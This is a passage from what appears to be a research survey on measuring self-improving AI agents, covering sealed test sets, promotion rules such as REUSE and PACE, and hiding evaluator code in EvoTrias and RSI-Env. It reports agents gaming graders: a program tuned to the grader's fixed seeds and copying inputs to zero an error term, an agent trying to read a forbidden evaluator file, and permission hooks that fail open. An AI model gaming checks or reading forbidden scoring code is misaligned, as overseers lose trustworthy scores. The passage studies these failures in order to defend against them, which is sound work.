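| Authorised by | A named researcher who does not tune the agent | The agent and its developers benefit from easier tests |
| Overlap scores | Old system 40 and 52; new system 43 and 56 | Allows readers to separate the two changes |
| Repeats | Three runs per score, all reported | Shows how much an unchanged system moves |

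A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. In practice, any edit to the file produces a different code, so researchers can show that sealed tasks stayed the same without publishing them. If an answer key is short, someone could hash every possible key until one matches. Adding a long, secret random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

Hashes cover only the contents of files. If the grader sends answers to a hosted model, or a task uses a live website, the model or website can change while every hash stays the same. For those parts, researchers can save the outputs and regularly rescore a few fixed answers.

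The budget entry should also cover the search, including how many candidates the loop tried. Zhou and colleagues point to evidence that both the search budget and the choice of harness matter when researchers attribute a gain to self-improvement.

Overlap scores are needed for more than one system. METR's revision moved the estimates for weak and strong models in opposite directions, so testing only one model on both suites would have given a misleading idea of the effect on the others. At a minimum, the original and final agents should be scored on both suites. Adding a few agents from the middle of the run would show whether the effect changes as the agent improves.

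### When the frozen reference is faulty

If a fixed reference evaluator turns out to contain mistakes, keeping it as the only measure would preserve the wrong scores. The researchers should instead release the repaired evaluator as version 2, rescore saved systems with it, and keep version 1 and its results. On the chart, the version 1 line stops and a separate version 2 line begins, with the rescored systems on both. The study can then base its conclusion on version 2 and report the original result beside it.

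If only the grader changed, old systems can be rescored from their saved answers. Otherwise they have to be run again, which for an agent requires its code, prompts, memory and tools, as well as the exact model it used. A company may withdraw a hosted model at any time, so old systems should be run on the new version of the measure as soon as it is ready. If an old system can't be rescored, its score should stay on the old curve and not be converted to the new scale.

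The way researchers look for faults can also favour one system. Developers tend to study the newest agent's failures, and so find tests that reject its correct work. They are less likely to find tests that accept its wrong answers, or tests that reject only the older agent's correct answers. Repairing only the faults they notice would exaggerate the gain, even under version 2.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a similar limitation, since it reveals little about the problems the model usually passed. A fairer audit would check a random sample of tasks, including passes and failures from both systems, without telling the reviewers which system produced each answer. Reviewers who see sealed tasks should not work on the agent afterwards.

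If the faulty evaluator also guided promotions, rescoring cannot recover the candidates that the loop might have kept under a better evaluator. Only a new search under version 2 could find them. When an evaluator is replaced during a run, the Red Queen Gödel Machine erases the affected scores from its search, but a published record should keep those scores under their original version number.

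## Reusing one hidden test set for many decisions: REUSE

A hidden test set can become less reliable even if its questions, answer key and harness never change. Each time a self-improvement loop tests a candidate and acts on the result, it tends to keep changes that suit those particular questions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a promotion rule called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It lets a loop consult the same hidden set repeatedly while limiting the chance of even one mistaken promotion in the whole run.

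### What luck produces on its own

In the first coding example, 99 edits with no effect led to about 4.2 promotions and a false gain of about 2.5 standard deviations of the score error. Chen and colleagues call this a null loop, meaning that no proposal is better or worse than the original and the score errors are independent and roughly normal.

The effect, often called the winner's curse, depends on how many candidates the loop scores, not on how many rounds it runs. The expected number of promotions is 2.9 with 25 useless proposals and 6.5 with 1,000. A loop that tries eight candidates in each of 200 rounds scores 1,600, and under the same assumptions its false gain would be about 3.4 standard deviations.

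Shared tasks make the effect smaller in a real loop, but adaptation can make it larger. Unlike a null loop, which has nothing to learn from its scores, a real proposer can see which edits raised the score and make more like them.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

In a machine-learning competition, a participant submits a list of predicted labels and sees what share of them is right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to exploit that number without knowing anything about the subject:

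1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no guesses.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels. Lists of random guesses score 50% on average, and the higher-scoring half average about 50.6%. After 1,000 submissions, a majority vote among the roughly 500 lists in that half gets about 61% of the hidden labels right, but it would get only 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. Rounding the scores to the nearest 1.6 points does not stop the attack.

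A self-improvement loop can accidentally do the same thing more slowly when it keeps edits that helped on the hidden tasks by luck and builds later candidates on those edits.

### Two remedies from 2015

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, in which a program called Thresholdout sits between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a candidate's average score, the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the program returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out items. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and it can give only a fixed number of such answers. For example, if a candidate scores 70% on the training data, the program would return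 70% if the held-out score were 69%, but something near 55% if it were 55%. The program also adds noise to the threshold it uses to decide whether the averages are close. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single held-out item would hardly change the probability of any answer. The analyst can therefore choose each question in light of all the earlier answers without learning much about particular items.

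Blum and Hardt's Ladder gives less feedback and needs no added noise. A leaderboard shows a participant's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, and changes it only when a new submission beats it by that margin. With a margin of 5 points and a displayed score of 40%, a submission that scores 43% leaves the display at 40%, while one that scores 46% moves it to 45%. When the display doesn't change, the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

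The proof that this works relies on counting what a participant could have seen. With a 5-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A record of which submissions raised it, and to what value, determines what a given participant submits next. The number of possible records is large but limited, so an organiser can treat every submission that any record could lead to as if it were fixed in advance, and apply ordinary statistics to the whole collection.

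Blum and Hardt show that the Ladder's largest error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's grows with the square root of that number. In the attack above, the ordinary leaderboard soon overstated the score badly, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. However, the guarantee is loose. With 2,000 labels and 200 submissions, no margin the organiser chooses guarantees at 95% confidence that the displayed score is within 25 points of the true score.

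It also assumes one display per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A self-improvement study that runs several searches against one test set and lets them share results is much like a participant with several accounts.

### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues separate three ways in which a loop can promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

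Choosing among candidates within a round is a small-scale case of the winner's curse. If eight candidates are no better than the incumbent and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes.

Errors from repeated testing add up over the run. Across 200 rounds of eight candidates, the same 5% test would let through about 80 useless candidates. The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves each of the 1,600 comparisons an allowed error rate of about 0.003%.

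Both problems would exist even if the researchers collected a new test set every round, but adaptive reuse occurs only when they keep the old one. A Bonferroni correction assumes that the candidates do not depend on the test data. That assumption fails when a candidate is built from edits that already did well on that data. The candidate may then pass with a very impressive result that is poor evidence of how it will perform on new tasks.

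### How REUSE decides

REUSE needs a development set, which the proposer may study freely, and a separate evaluation set S of n tasks. Two conditions have to hold. The researchers must draw S at random from the kind of task they care about, independently of everything that shaped the initial system and the development data. And the proposer may learn about S only through the promotion decisions. Each round then works as follows:

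1. The proposer generates K candidates, using the development data and the earlier decisions.
2. The harness compares each candidate with the incumbent on S, and counts the tasks that only the candidate solves (wins) and those that only the incumbent solves (losses).
3. For each candidate, it computes the chance of getting at least that many wins if every disagreement were a fair coin toss. This is a paired sign test, and it ignores tasks that both systems solve or both fail.
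4. A candidate passes if that chance is below a limit that depends on the round and on the number of promotions so far.
5. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest gain on S becomes the incumbent. The proposer learns which candidate won, or that none did, and nothing else.

The limit comes from counting possible histories, as in the Ladder. Before round t there have been t − 1 decisions. If p of them were promotions, there are C(t−1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and K possible winners for each, which makes C(t−1, p)·K^p possible histories. With the development data and any random choices of the proposer held fixed, each history determines the incumbent and the K candidates, and S affects them only through that history. Every comparison the loop could make is therefore on a list that could, in principle, be written down before looking at S, so adaptive reuse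 amounts to ordinary repeated testing over a much longer list.

For a total error rate α, each comparison on that list gets the allowance

δ = α·w_t·v_p / [C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1)],

with w_t = 1/[t(t+1)] and v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]. One factor of K in the denominator covers the choice within the round, and the rest of the denominator covers the histories. The weights w_t add up to 1 over all rounds, and the v_p add up to 1 over all numbers of promotions, so the allowances on the whole list add up to at most α. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the kind of task that S represents, and the researchers do not have to decide in advance how long the run will be.

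Suppose the loop is in round 10, has made two promotions, and tests eight candidates per round. There are 36 ways to place two promotions in nine rounds and 64 pairs of winners, which gives 2,304 histories and, with eight candidates for each, 18,432 comparisons. The weights are 1/110 and 1/12. The allowance is therefore

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 18,432) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Nine rounds with nine possible outcomes each allow about 387 million histories. A rule that treated them all alike would have to be far stricter for a loop that had promoted only twice than a rule that sorts histories by number of promotions.

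REUSE splits δ equally between the sign test and a lower estimate of how much the candidate improved. The table shows how many wins a candidate needs if it and the incumbent disagree on 100 tasks.

| Rule | Allowance for the test | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 5% test | 0.05 | 59 |
| Bonferroni over 1,600 comparisons | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 71 |
| REUSE, round 1, eight candidates | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 67 |
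| REUSE, round 10 after two promotions, one candidate per round | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 75 |
| REUSE, round 10 after two promotions, eight candidates per round | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 80 |

Eighty wins and 20 losses give a net gain of 60 tasks, or 3 percentage points on a set of 2,000. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree. With d = 5% and the δ above, this is 3.2 points for 2,000 tasks and 1.4 points for 10,000.

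The rule is close to useless on a small benchmark. In the running example, the coding agent has 100 tasks, and the new version's results might differ from the old one's on 20 of them. Even if the new version won all 20, it would fail in round 10, because the chance of 20 heads in a row, about one in a million, is still too high. It would need at least 30 wins and no losses to pass.

### Can accept-or-reject decisions really leak that much?

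Sun and colleagues defend the penalty for histories against the objection that each decision reveals too little to justify it. They describe a proposer that cheats using decisions alone. It combines a small real improvement with a quirk that has no effect on average. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate is promoted only if the quirk happens to help on S by at least, for example, two standard errors, so each promotion identifies a quirk that helps on S by chance.

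After 16 such promotions, the proposer submits a candidate that applies all 16 quirks a second time and makes no real improvement. The lucky gains from the quirks add up to at least 32 standard errors of a single quirk, while the standard error of their sum is only 4 times that of a single quirk. The candidate therefore beats the incumbent by about eight standard errors, far more than a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests requires.

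For a class of threshold rules similar to REUSE, the required evidence must grow with the number of promotions at about the rate REUSE uses. Otherwise, some proposer can eventually force a false promotion. The proof constructs such a proposer using graded scores, so it doesn't show that every rule for pass-or-fail tasks needs as much evidence. An ordinary language model is also unlikely to follow the proposer's scheme. REUSE requires much of its evidence because its guarantee covers even the worst possible proposer.

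### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting forest cover type from measurements such as elevation and soil. The task was to tell one cover type from the other six. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional machine-learning program. Each method ran with 30 random seeds, with a hidden set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples for each seed. Another 50,000 examples, which no method used, served as the audit. A promotion counted as false if it brought no gain on the audit examples.

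The comparison included several promotion rules. Best-of-K promotes whichever candidate has the largest gain on the hidden set, however small. The PACE-style rule applies a paired test at the 5% level to every candidate, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides that 5% by 1,600. These are the results with 2,000 hidden examples, with gains in percentage points:

| Rule | True gain | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Overstatement of the final gain |
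|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

About one in five best-of-K promotions was false. Using five times as much hidden data reduced false promotions only from 75 to 71. REUSE again had no false promotions, and both rules gained 7.19 points.

REUSE made no false promotions in these 60 runs. That is consistent with its guarantee of at most a 5% chance of a false promotion per run, although 60 runs are too few to rule out a rate just under 5%. The rule also produced usable lower bounds on the gain from the reused set alone. Comparing the final system directly with the original guaranteed an average gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 with 10,000. Adding up the lower bounds for the separate promotions guaranteed only 0.9 and 2.7, because each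 promotion has its own margin of error.

The true gain of 7.02 points is harder to attribute to the promotion rule. According to the table of required wins, REUSE should be at least as strict as Bonferroni by round 10, yet it gained three times as much. The larger gain probably came from a difference in how the two loops searched. The REUSE proposer improved a draft on 20,000 development examples, and a draft could go to the hidden set only after passing a statistical threshold on those examples. In ten further runs with the same settings, the loop consulted the hidden set only about four times in 200 rounds. Since t counts only those consultations, the allowance stayed large. With one candidate per submission, a fourth submission after two promotions needs 71 wins out of 100, the same as Bonferroni.

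When Sun and colleagues removed the drafts and sent one candidate to the hidden set in every round, the rule still made no false promotions, but it promoted only 1.0 candidates per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. A team that uses REUSE without a large development set should expect similar results.

The drafts may also have changed the direction of the search. No run of the other seven methods gained more than 7.44 points, while six of the 60 REUSE runs gained between 9 and 11. With 2,000 examples, the weakest REUSE run gained 4.8 points, less than the weakest best-of-K run, so REUSE's gains varied more than best-of-K's even though their averages were nearly equal.

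A smaller experiment measured the effect of the hidden test alone. It used only 500 development examples and a lax threshold, so poor candidates reached the hidden set more often. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent and made 47 promotions, none of them false. The same loop without the hidden test made six false promotions, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. The final systems from the two loops were about equally good.

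### Gates with weaker guarantees: PACE and RSEA

*PACE: Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a rule that requires less testing. (It is unrelated to the method of the same name for predicting benchmark scores.) PACE also compares the candidate and incumbent on the same tasks and ignores ties, but it treats the disagreements as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each candidate win and by 0.5 after each loss, and promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20. A candidate needs eight wins if it has no losses and ten if it has one.

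If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter when the test stops, so the harness can promote an obviously better candidate after a few tasks instead of running the whole set.

The 5% applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false promotions on average. The proof also does not cover candidates shaped by earlier results on the same tasks. Shawn treats that as a practical matter to settle by experiment.

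In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models edited their own instructions for school mathematics problems and reused the same 40 development problems every round. When no real improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly, promoting every higher-scoring edit led to 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72% to 100% of those promotions showed no gain on 120 other problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With PACE, there was less than one promotion per run on average, and accuracy stayed at its starting level. A simple paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, so most of the benefit comes from pairing and a demanding threshold. The bets mainly reduce the number of evaluations, by about 18% compared with promoting every higher-scoring edit.

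That caution can mean missing some real improvement. When about 18 points of improvement were available, PACE gained 14 on average. The PACE-style rule in the forest-cover experiment used a fixed-size test instead of the bets, so its four false promotions are not direct evidence about PACE.

RSEA (Recursive Self-Evolving Agent) has no error allowance. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026), an agent rewrites its written strategy, skills and procedures using records of its attempts on one set of tasks, and the loop scores the new version on a separate validation set. If the new version scores at least as well as the current one, it becomes the basis for the next rewrite. The loop saves it as the best version only if it scores higher than every earlier version, including the original agent, which has no notes. If no version beats the original,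 the loop returns the original.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Nguyen and colleagues also ran the loop without a validation set, choosing versions by their scores on the tasks used for rewriting. The agent chosen this way scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the final test. The agent chosen with the validation set scored 67.3% on the final test, and the original agent scored 63.6%. Using a validation set therefore prevented a heavily inflated score from being reported, but it improved the final test score by only 0.6 percentage points.

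Nguyen and colleagues describe their gate as safe because the saved version never does worse than the original on the validation set. It could still do worse on new tasks, as they acknowledge for small validation sets. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the best validation score rose from 20% to 36% over the run, but on the 60 test tasks the final agent scored 40.0% and the original 41.7%, a difference of one task. The agent probably got neither better nor worse, so the 16-point rise in validation score would have been a misleading measure of progress.

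### How much does the reuse matter in practice?

REUSE's own experiment provides the plainest objection to it. After 1,600 candidates per run, best-of-K overstated its final gain by less than half a point, and its 75 false promotions did not leave it with a worse system. A false promotion usually did little damage, and later real improvements more than made up for it. Researchers who want only a good final system and have fresh tasks for the final report may lose little by promoting the highest-scoring candidate.

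Older studies of Kaggle competitions and of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers have reused for years, also found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite these studies. When Blum and Hardt rescored a real Kaggle competition with the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed. The top teams scored slightly worse on the reused public labels than on the private ones, a difference that chance can explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that participants who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are already using something like the Ladder.

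This is less reassuring about automated loops than about people. The Kaggle competition had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, or about nine per team, while one forest-cover run tried up to 1,600 candidates from a single proposer. But that proposer could change only a few settings, such as decision tree depth or the choice of columns, so it had few ways to fit the hidden examples by accident. An agent that rewrites its own code has many more ways to do so, and nobody has yet measured how much it would overfit under the same conditions. Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding agents and model training next.

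Testing coding agents this way will be expensive. A trained classifier can label 2,000 examples almost instantly, and the experiment saved the predictions for reuse. Running eight coding agents on 2,000 tasks takes 16,000 attempts per round, and few coding benchmarks have 2,000 tasks. Screening agents on development data reduces the number of attempts but not the number of tasks needed for a convincing result.

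False promotions matter more when a study makes claims about the intermediate steps. If a study reports 13 successful self-improvements but two or three of them did nothing, its description of the process is wrong even if its final score is right. Unnecessary changes also make an agent harder to understand, and they may remove something the tests don't cover, such as the overlapping safeguards in the SEAL case. REUSE reached the same average gain with a quarter as many promotions.

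Withholding the scores makes faults harder to find. A proposer that receives only "rejected" cannot determine whether its candidate narrowly missed the threshold or failed every task because of a typo. The development set has to supply that information, which it can do only if it resembles the hidden set. Researchers can still look at the full results, provided that nothing they learn reaches the proposer or influences their own changes to the system before the run ends.

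Sun and colleagues suggest that later versions could release rounded scores, as long as the rule accounts for the extra information. If the proposer also received one of ten rounded scores after every round, each two-promotion history before round 10 would split into a billion possible histories. The candidate that needed 80 wins out of 100 would then need 92.

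## Hiding the scoring code from the search: EvoTrias

REUSE limits what a proposer can learn from promotion decisions, but this doesn't help if the proposer can read the evaluator's source code, which often contains the test cases or the random seeds that generate them. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that several published systems left this code readable, and measured how reading it changed the scores. They also built EvoTrias, a system that keeps the code private.

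### Directing, writing and judging

In *program evolution*, the loop improves a program, such as a filter that removes noise from a signal. The language model that writes the program stays the same, as in SEAL's Atari games.

Ai and colleagues divide the work into three decisions. *Govern* covers which earlier versions to build on, which lessons to pass on and when to change the direction of the search. *Propose* constructs the next candidate, and *judge* determines whether it is valid and how well it scores.

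Existing systems differ mostly in what directs the search. In *AdaEvolve* (Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm directs it by giving more of the budget to groups of programs that are still improving, and a single model call writes each candidate. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents both direct the search and write the candidates, deciding what to read, when to test and what to write in their shared notes.

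EvoTrias goes back to using an algorithm to direct the search, but a coding agent still writes the programs. For each new candidate, the algorithm picks a parent program, up to three others as inspiration, and some relevant notes. The agent works from that material and submits a program. A run has 50 of these turns. If its program fails, the agent gets up to two more attempts, but it must stop at the first valid result, so it cannot use the remaining attempts to raise a score.

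### Which systems left the evaluator readable

Ai and colleagues read the September 2026 code of four earlier systems and found that none kept the evaluator's source code away from the search.

By their account, three of the four systems, including CORAL, deliberately point a model or an agent to the scoring code. When progress stalls, AdaEvolve has a separate model study the problem description, the evaluator and recent failures, then adds the tactics it suggests to the prompts for later candidates. EvoX gives the scoring code to a model that writes guidance for the search, and asks that model to trace how the score is calculated. OpenEvolve doesn't pass the scoring code to a model in the benchmark runs, but nothing prevents the search from reading it.

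The two accounts of CORAL differ on whether agents can read the grader. Qu and colleagues write that agents can call the evaluator but cannot see the details of the grader, which is in a private directory. According to Ai and colleagues, that directory protects any answer keys in the released code, but each agent's workspace contains a readable copy of the grader, and the instructions invite the agent to read it. CORAL's paper dates from April, so the code may have changed between the two accounts. Readers who want to rely on a study's isolation would need to check the version of the code that produced its results.

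### What to publish and what to withhold

EvoTrias separates a public contract from a private evaluator. The contract gives the objective, the constraints, the meaning of the metrics, the time limits and the budget. The evaluator takes a program x and returns only

y = (v, f, m),

where v says whether the program is valid, f is its overall score (the fitness), and m is a set of aggregate metrics. The agent cannot report a score of its own, because the system reads v and f from the evaluator's result file.

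For Signal Processing, the noise-filtering task in the exposure experiment, the split could look like this:

| Public | Private |
|---|---|
| The task: recover a changing signal from a noisy recording | The particular recordings used for scoring |
| The input (a signal and a window size) and the required output | The random seeds that generate the recordings |
| What makes an output invalid | The clean signals behind the noise |
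| What each metric measures and how the metrics combine | The source code of the evaluator |
| Time per run and number of submissions | Results on each separate recording |

The public description has to be complete, or the agent will be marked on requirements it wasn't given. Astra's memo question in EvalResearchBench had this fault until a pilot exposed it. The description should also state the range of inputs the program must handle and include a few practice cases that aren't in the private set.

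Hiding the scoring code may not hide the exact formula, which researchers might hesitate to publish because an agent could exploit it. In one protected run of EvoTrias, an agent's note gives the smoothness score as 1/(1 + s/20), where s is the number of times the filtered signal changes direction. The agent could have worked this out from the returned metrics alone. One program had 18 changes and a smoothness of 0.526, another had 7.8 and 0.719, and both pairs fit the formula.

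The evaluator needs to be hidden only from the search. Readers still need it to check the result, so researchers can publish its hash before the run and its code afterwards.

### Three protections

In EvoTrias, every prompt for writing a candidate includes an instruction not to read the evaluator, which works only if the agent complies. In a Circle Packing run, where the task is to fit circles into a square, an agent tried to open the evaluator's file despite the instruction. One logged attempt doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a prompt alone is a weak barrier.

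On benchmarks that allow it, the evaluator runs as an isolated service that accepts programs and returns results, so the agent can't read the scoring code even if it tries.

**Denied reads.** Before each tool call, the software that runs the agent starts a small program called a hook, which identifies the agent's role and checks the call against a list of rules. The hook blocks attempts to open or search the evaluator's source. In the benchmark runs, it also limits the shell to calling the evaluator and creating the agent's own folders. In the Circle Packing case, the hook stopped the read and told the agent why. A second set of rules blocks access to other candidates' results unless the algorithm has selected them for this task.

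The hooks don't depend on compliance either, but they can fail. If a rule crashes, the system logs the error and skips that rule. If the hooks time out, no rules run. In both cases the call apparently falls back to the agent software's ordinary permissions, which may allow the read. It would be safer to deny the call by default.

Hooks also check only what the agent does, not what its program does when the evaluator runs it. A submitted program on the same machine as the evaluator could try to open the files. Preventing that requires isolating the whole environment, which RSI-Env, the next case, attempts.

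Restricting the shell also prevents the agent from testing a program before submitting it. How much this matters depends on the task. CORAL's agents tested their work locally before 57% of submissions when making a computing kernel run faster, but before only 11% when packing shapes into a grid.

### The exposure experiment

Ai and colleagues tested CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and EvoTrias, each with the evaluator exposed and with it protected. They ran each of the six combinations three times. CORAL has no hooks that block access to the evaluator, so they added equivalent ones for its protected runs.

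The score on Signal Processing combines smoothness, tracking error, false reversals, correlation with the true signal and noise reduction. The search scored every candidate on the same five recordings. Afterwards, the researchers scored each run's final program once on those five and once on each of two new sets, so the new sets served as an audit.

| | Original | New cases of the same kind | Shifted cases |
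|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Types of signal | 5 | The same 5 | Wider versions of the 5, plus 5 new ones |
| Length in samples | 500 to 900 | 529 to 997 | 457 to 1,217 |
| Window size | 20 | 20 | 9 to 67 |
| Noise | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian and several other kinds |

The next table gives the average scores. The rows marked "difference" subtract the protected score from the exposed one.

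| System | Evaluator | Original | Same kind | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| | Difference | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| | Difference | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
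| | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
| | Difference | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |

Exposure raised the original score by 0.093 on average, but the advantage was only 0.009 on the shifted cases. The original scores alone therefore made the exposed programs look much better than they were.

On new cases of the same kind, however, all three systems did better with the evaluator exposed, by 0.052 on average. More than half of the apparent gain therefore carried over to new signals like the original five. The proportion ranged from about four-fifths for CORAL with one agent to about one-fifth for EvoTrias.

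### Learning the rule and fitting the cases

An evaluator's source code contains two kinds of information. The first is the scoring rule, which defines good work. In a protected run, an agent that knew direction changes were penalized added a separate step to remove small ones. Direction changes fell from 18 to 5.4, and the score rose from 0.725 to 0.814. The output's correlation with the true signal fell slightly, but the step would also work on other noisy signals.

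Programs can also be tuned to the fixed test cases. One program from an exposed run of CORAL sorts each signal into one of the evaluator's five types and applies a procedure tuned for that type. According to a comment in the code, the settings were tuned against the grader's fixed seeds. The program does almost no filtering on signals shorter than 500 samples, since the evaluator has none that short. It scored 0.809 on the original cases, 0.784 on new ones of the same kind and 0.688 on the shifted ones.

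A program from a protected run of EvoTrias estimates the noise level and the signal's typical timescale from whatever input it receives. It scored 0.719, 0.724 and 0.730. The two programs come from different systems, so comparing them illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the effect of exposure.

Readable test cases also make the submission limit easier to evade. An agent with the scoring code and a working shell can run the code itself any number of times without those runs counting towards the 50 turns.

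The same CORAL program shows that the scoring rule can be exploited too. It copies the last noisy input value into the output, which sets one of the evaluator's error terms to zero without filtering anything. Testing on new signals cannot reveal this shortcut, because all three sets use the same scoring code. Some of the gain that remained on the shifted cases could therefore come from exploiting the rule. In the SEAL case, an audit with a biased judge repeats the judge's mistakes for the same reason. Detecting the shortcut would require a different measure of filtering quality, or a person to listen to or look at the output.

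### Circle Packing as a comparison

Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison on Circle Packing, where the goal is to place 26 circles in a unit square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Exposure changed the scores by less than 1%. They attribute this to the evaluator scoring the one arrangement that the task asks for, so there are no hidden cases to fit and a solution that does well on the test has by definition solved the problem.

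That explanation is sensible, but the result would probably have looked the same even if it were wrong. In the study's main comparison, which used the same model and a protected evaluator, all three systems already averaged within half a percent of the study's best total, so exposing the evaluator had almost no room to raise the score. A better test would be a single-answer problem on which systems still fell well short of the best score when the evaluator was protected.

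### How firm is the result?

The increase on the original cases is fairly well supported. In the three protected runs of each system, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.006, far below the differences of 0.070 to 0.129. The increase also appears in CORAL, which makes it harder to attribute to the researchers' interest in their own system.

The losses on the shifted cases are much less certain. In another experiment in the study, three more protected runs of EvoTrias with the same model averaged 0.760 on the original cases, compared with 0.733 here. That difference of 0.027 between two batches of the same system is larger than the apparent 0.020 loss from exposure. The study used three runs per setting and reported only averages for the shifted cases. Its data support the claim that most of the advantage disappeared for two of the three systems, but they don't establish that exposure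 made any program worse.

Ai and colleagues designed the shifted set to break regularities that a program could exploit in the original evaluator, including the fixed window size and the link between a signal's length and its type. A program that relied on these regularities was bound to do worse on the shifted set. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real inputs vary that widely.

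Ai and colleagues say the two EvoTrias settings differ only in access to the evaluator's source, but they exposed the source by turning off all the permission hooks. Those hooks also restrict the shell and block access to other candidates' results, so agents in the exposed setting may have gained those freedoms too. Their prompts also encouraged them to read the source. The experiment therefore compares encouraging agents to read the source with blocking them from it, and a system that merely left the file unprotected might show a smaller effect.

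The search can still adapt to the scores when the code is hidden, because the evaluator returns the fitness and metrics after every submission. EvoTrias called the evaluator about 56 times per run on the mathematical tasks, which include this one. The programs it produced with the code hidden scored almost the same on new signals as on the original five, so any adaptation to the scores did little harm in runs of this length.

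The experiment exposed the scoring rule and the test cases together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A third setting could separate their effects by giving the agents the full formula and its weights but keeping the five recordings and their seeds private. If programs written in that setting matched those from the exposed setting on new signals, without the inflated original score, researchers could publish the whole rule and hide only the cases.

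## Withholding the benchmark while the agent improves: RSI-Env

EvoTrias hides its scoring code but still returns a score after every submission. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) withheld the scores too, and in most runs the agent did not know which benchmarks it would face. The agent had up to ten rounds of three hours each and had to build its own tests to find out whether it was improving. A separate program, the Host Controller, ran the formal evaluation.

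The system starts as Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized language model, in a minimal scaffold with two tools, one to run shell commands and one to summarise its own history. In each round, a proposer may rewrite the scaffold, train the model, or do both. In *Self* runs the system is its own proposer, so each accepted version carries out the next round. In *Teacher* runs the proposer is a fixed outside agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

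The proposer gets one of three kinds of goal, and only the first two withhold the benchmark. In Open-General runs, the goal is just to make the agent more capable. In Capability-Directed runs, the goal is to improve the agent in a broad area: reasoning, knowledge, or "agentic" work, which means multi-step tasks with tools. In Benchmark-Guided runs, the goal names a benchmark, and the proposer can request results on it.

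### A round without a score

At the start of each round, the agent reads its journal, its earlier experiments and the history of accepted versions. It then looks for a weakness, makes a change, and tests the change on examples it wrote itself.

Accepting a new version ends the current round, and the successor has to continue from the journal. Before it submits an update, the agent must therefore record its hypotheses, local test results, changed files, failures, conclusions and the source of any training data. A coding agent might note that it had tested itself on 20 small bugs it had written, fixed 9 with its old instructions and 13 with new ones, and abandoned a third version that kept timing out. Its successor could then avoid retrying the third version.

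The controller accepts an update if the new version loads and produces output, regardless of its benchmark score. In the Open-General and Capability-Directed runs, the benchmarks therefore serve strictly as an audit, and the final scores are free of the winner's curse, the upward bias that comes from selecting versions by their scores.

However, a version that runs but performs worse also passes. In its Open-General run, GPT-5.6 Sol made ten accepted scaffold changes in 1.27 of the 30 hours available. The final version scored below the original on all four benchmarks, and its accuracy in competition mathematics fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. SEAL's hidden comparison is meant to prevent that kind of decline.

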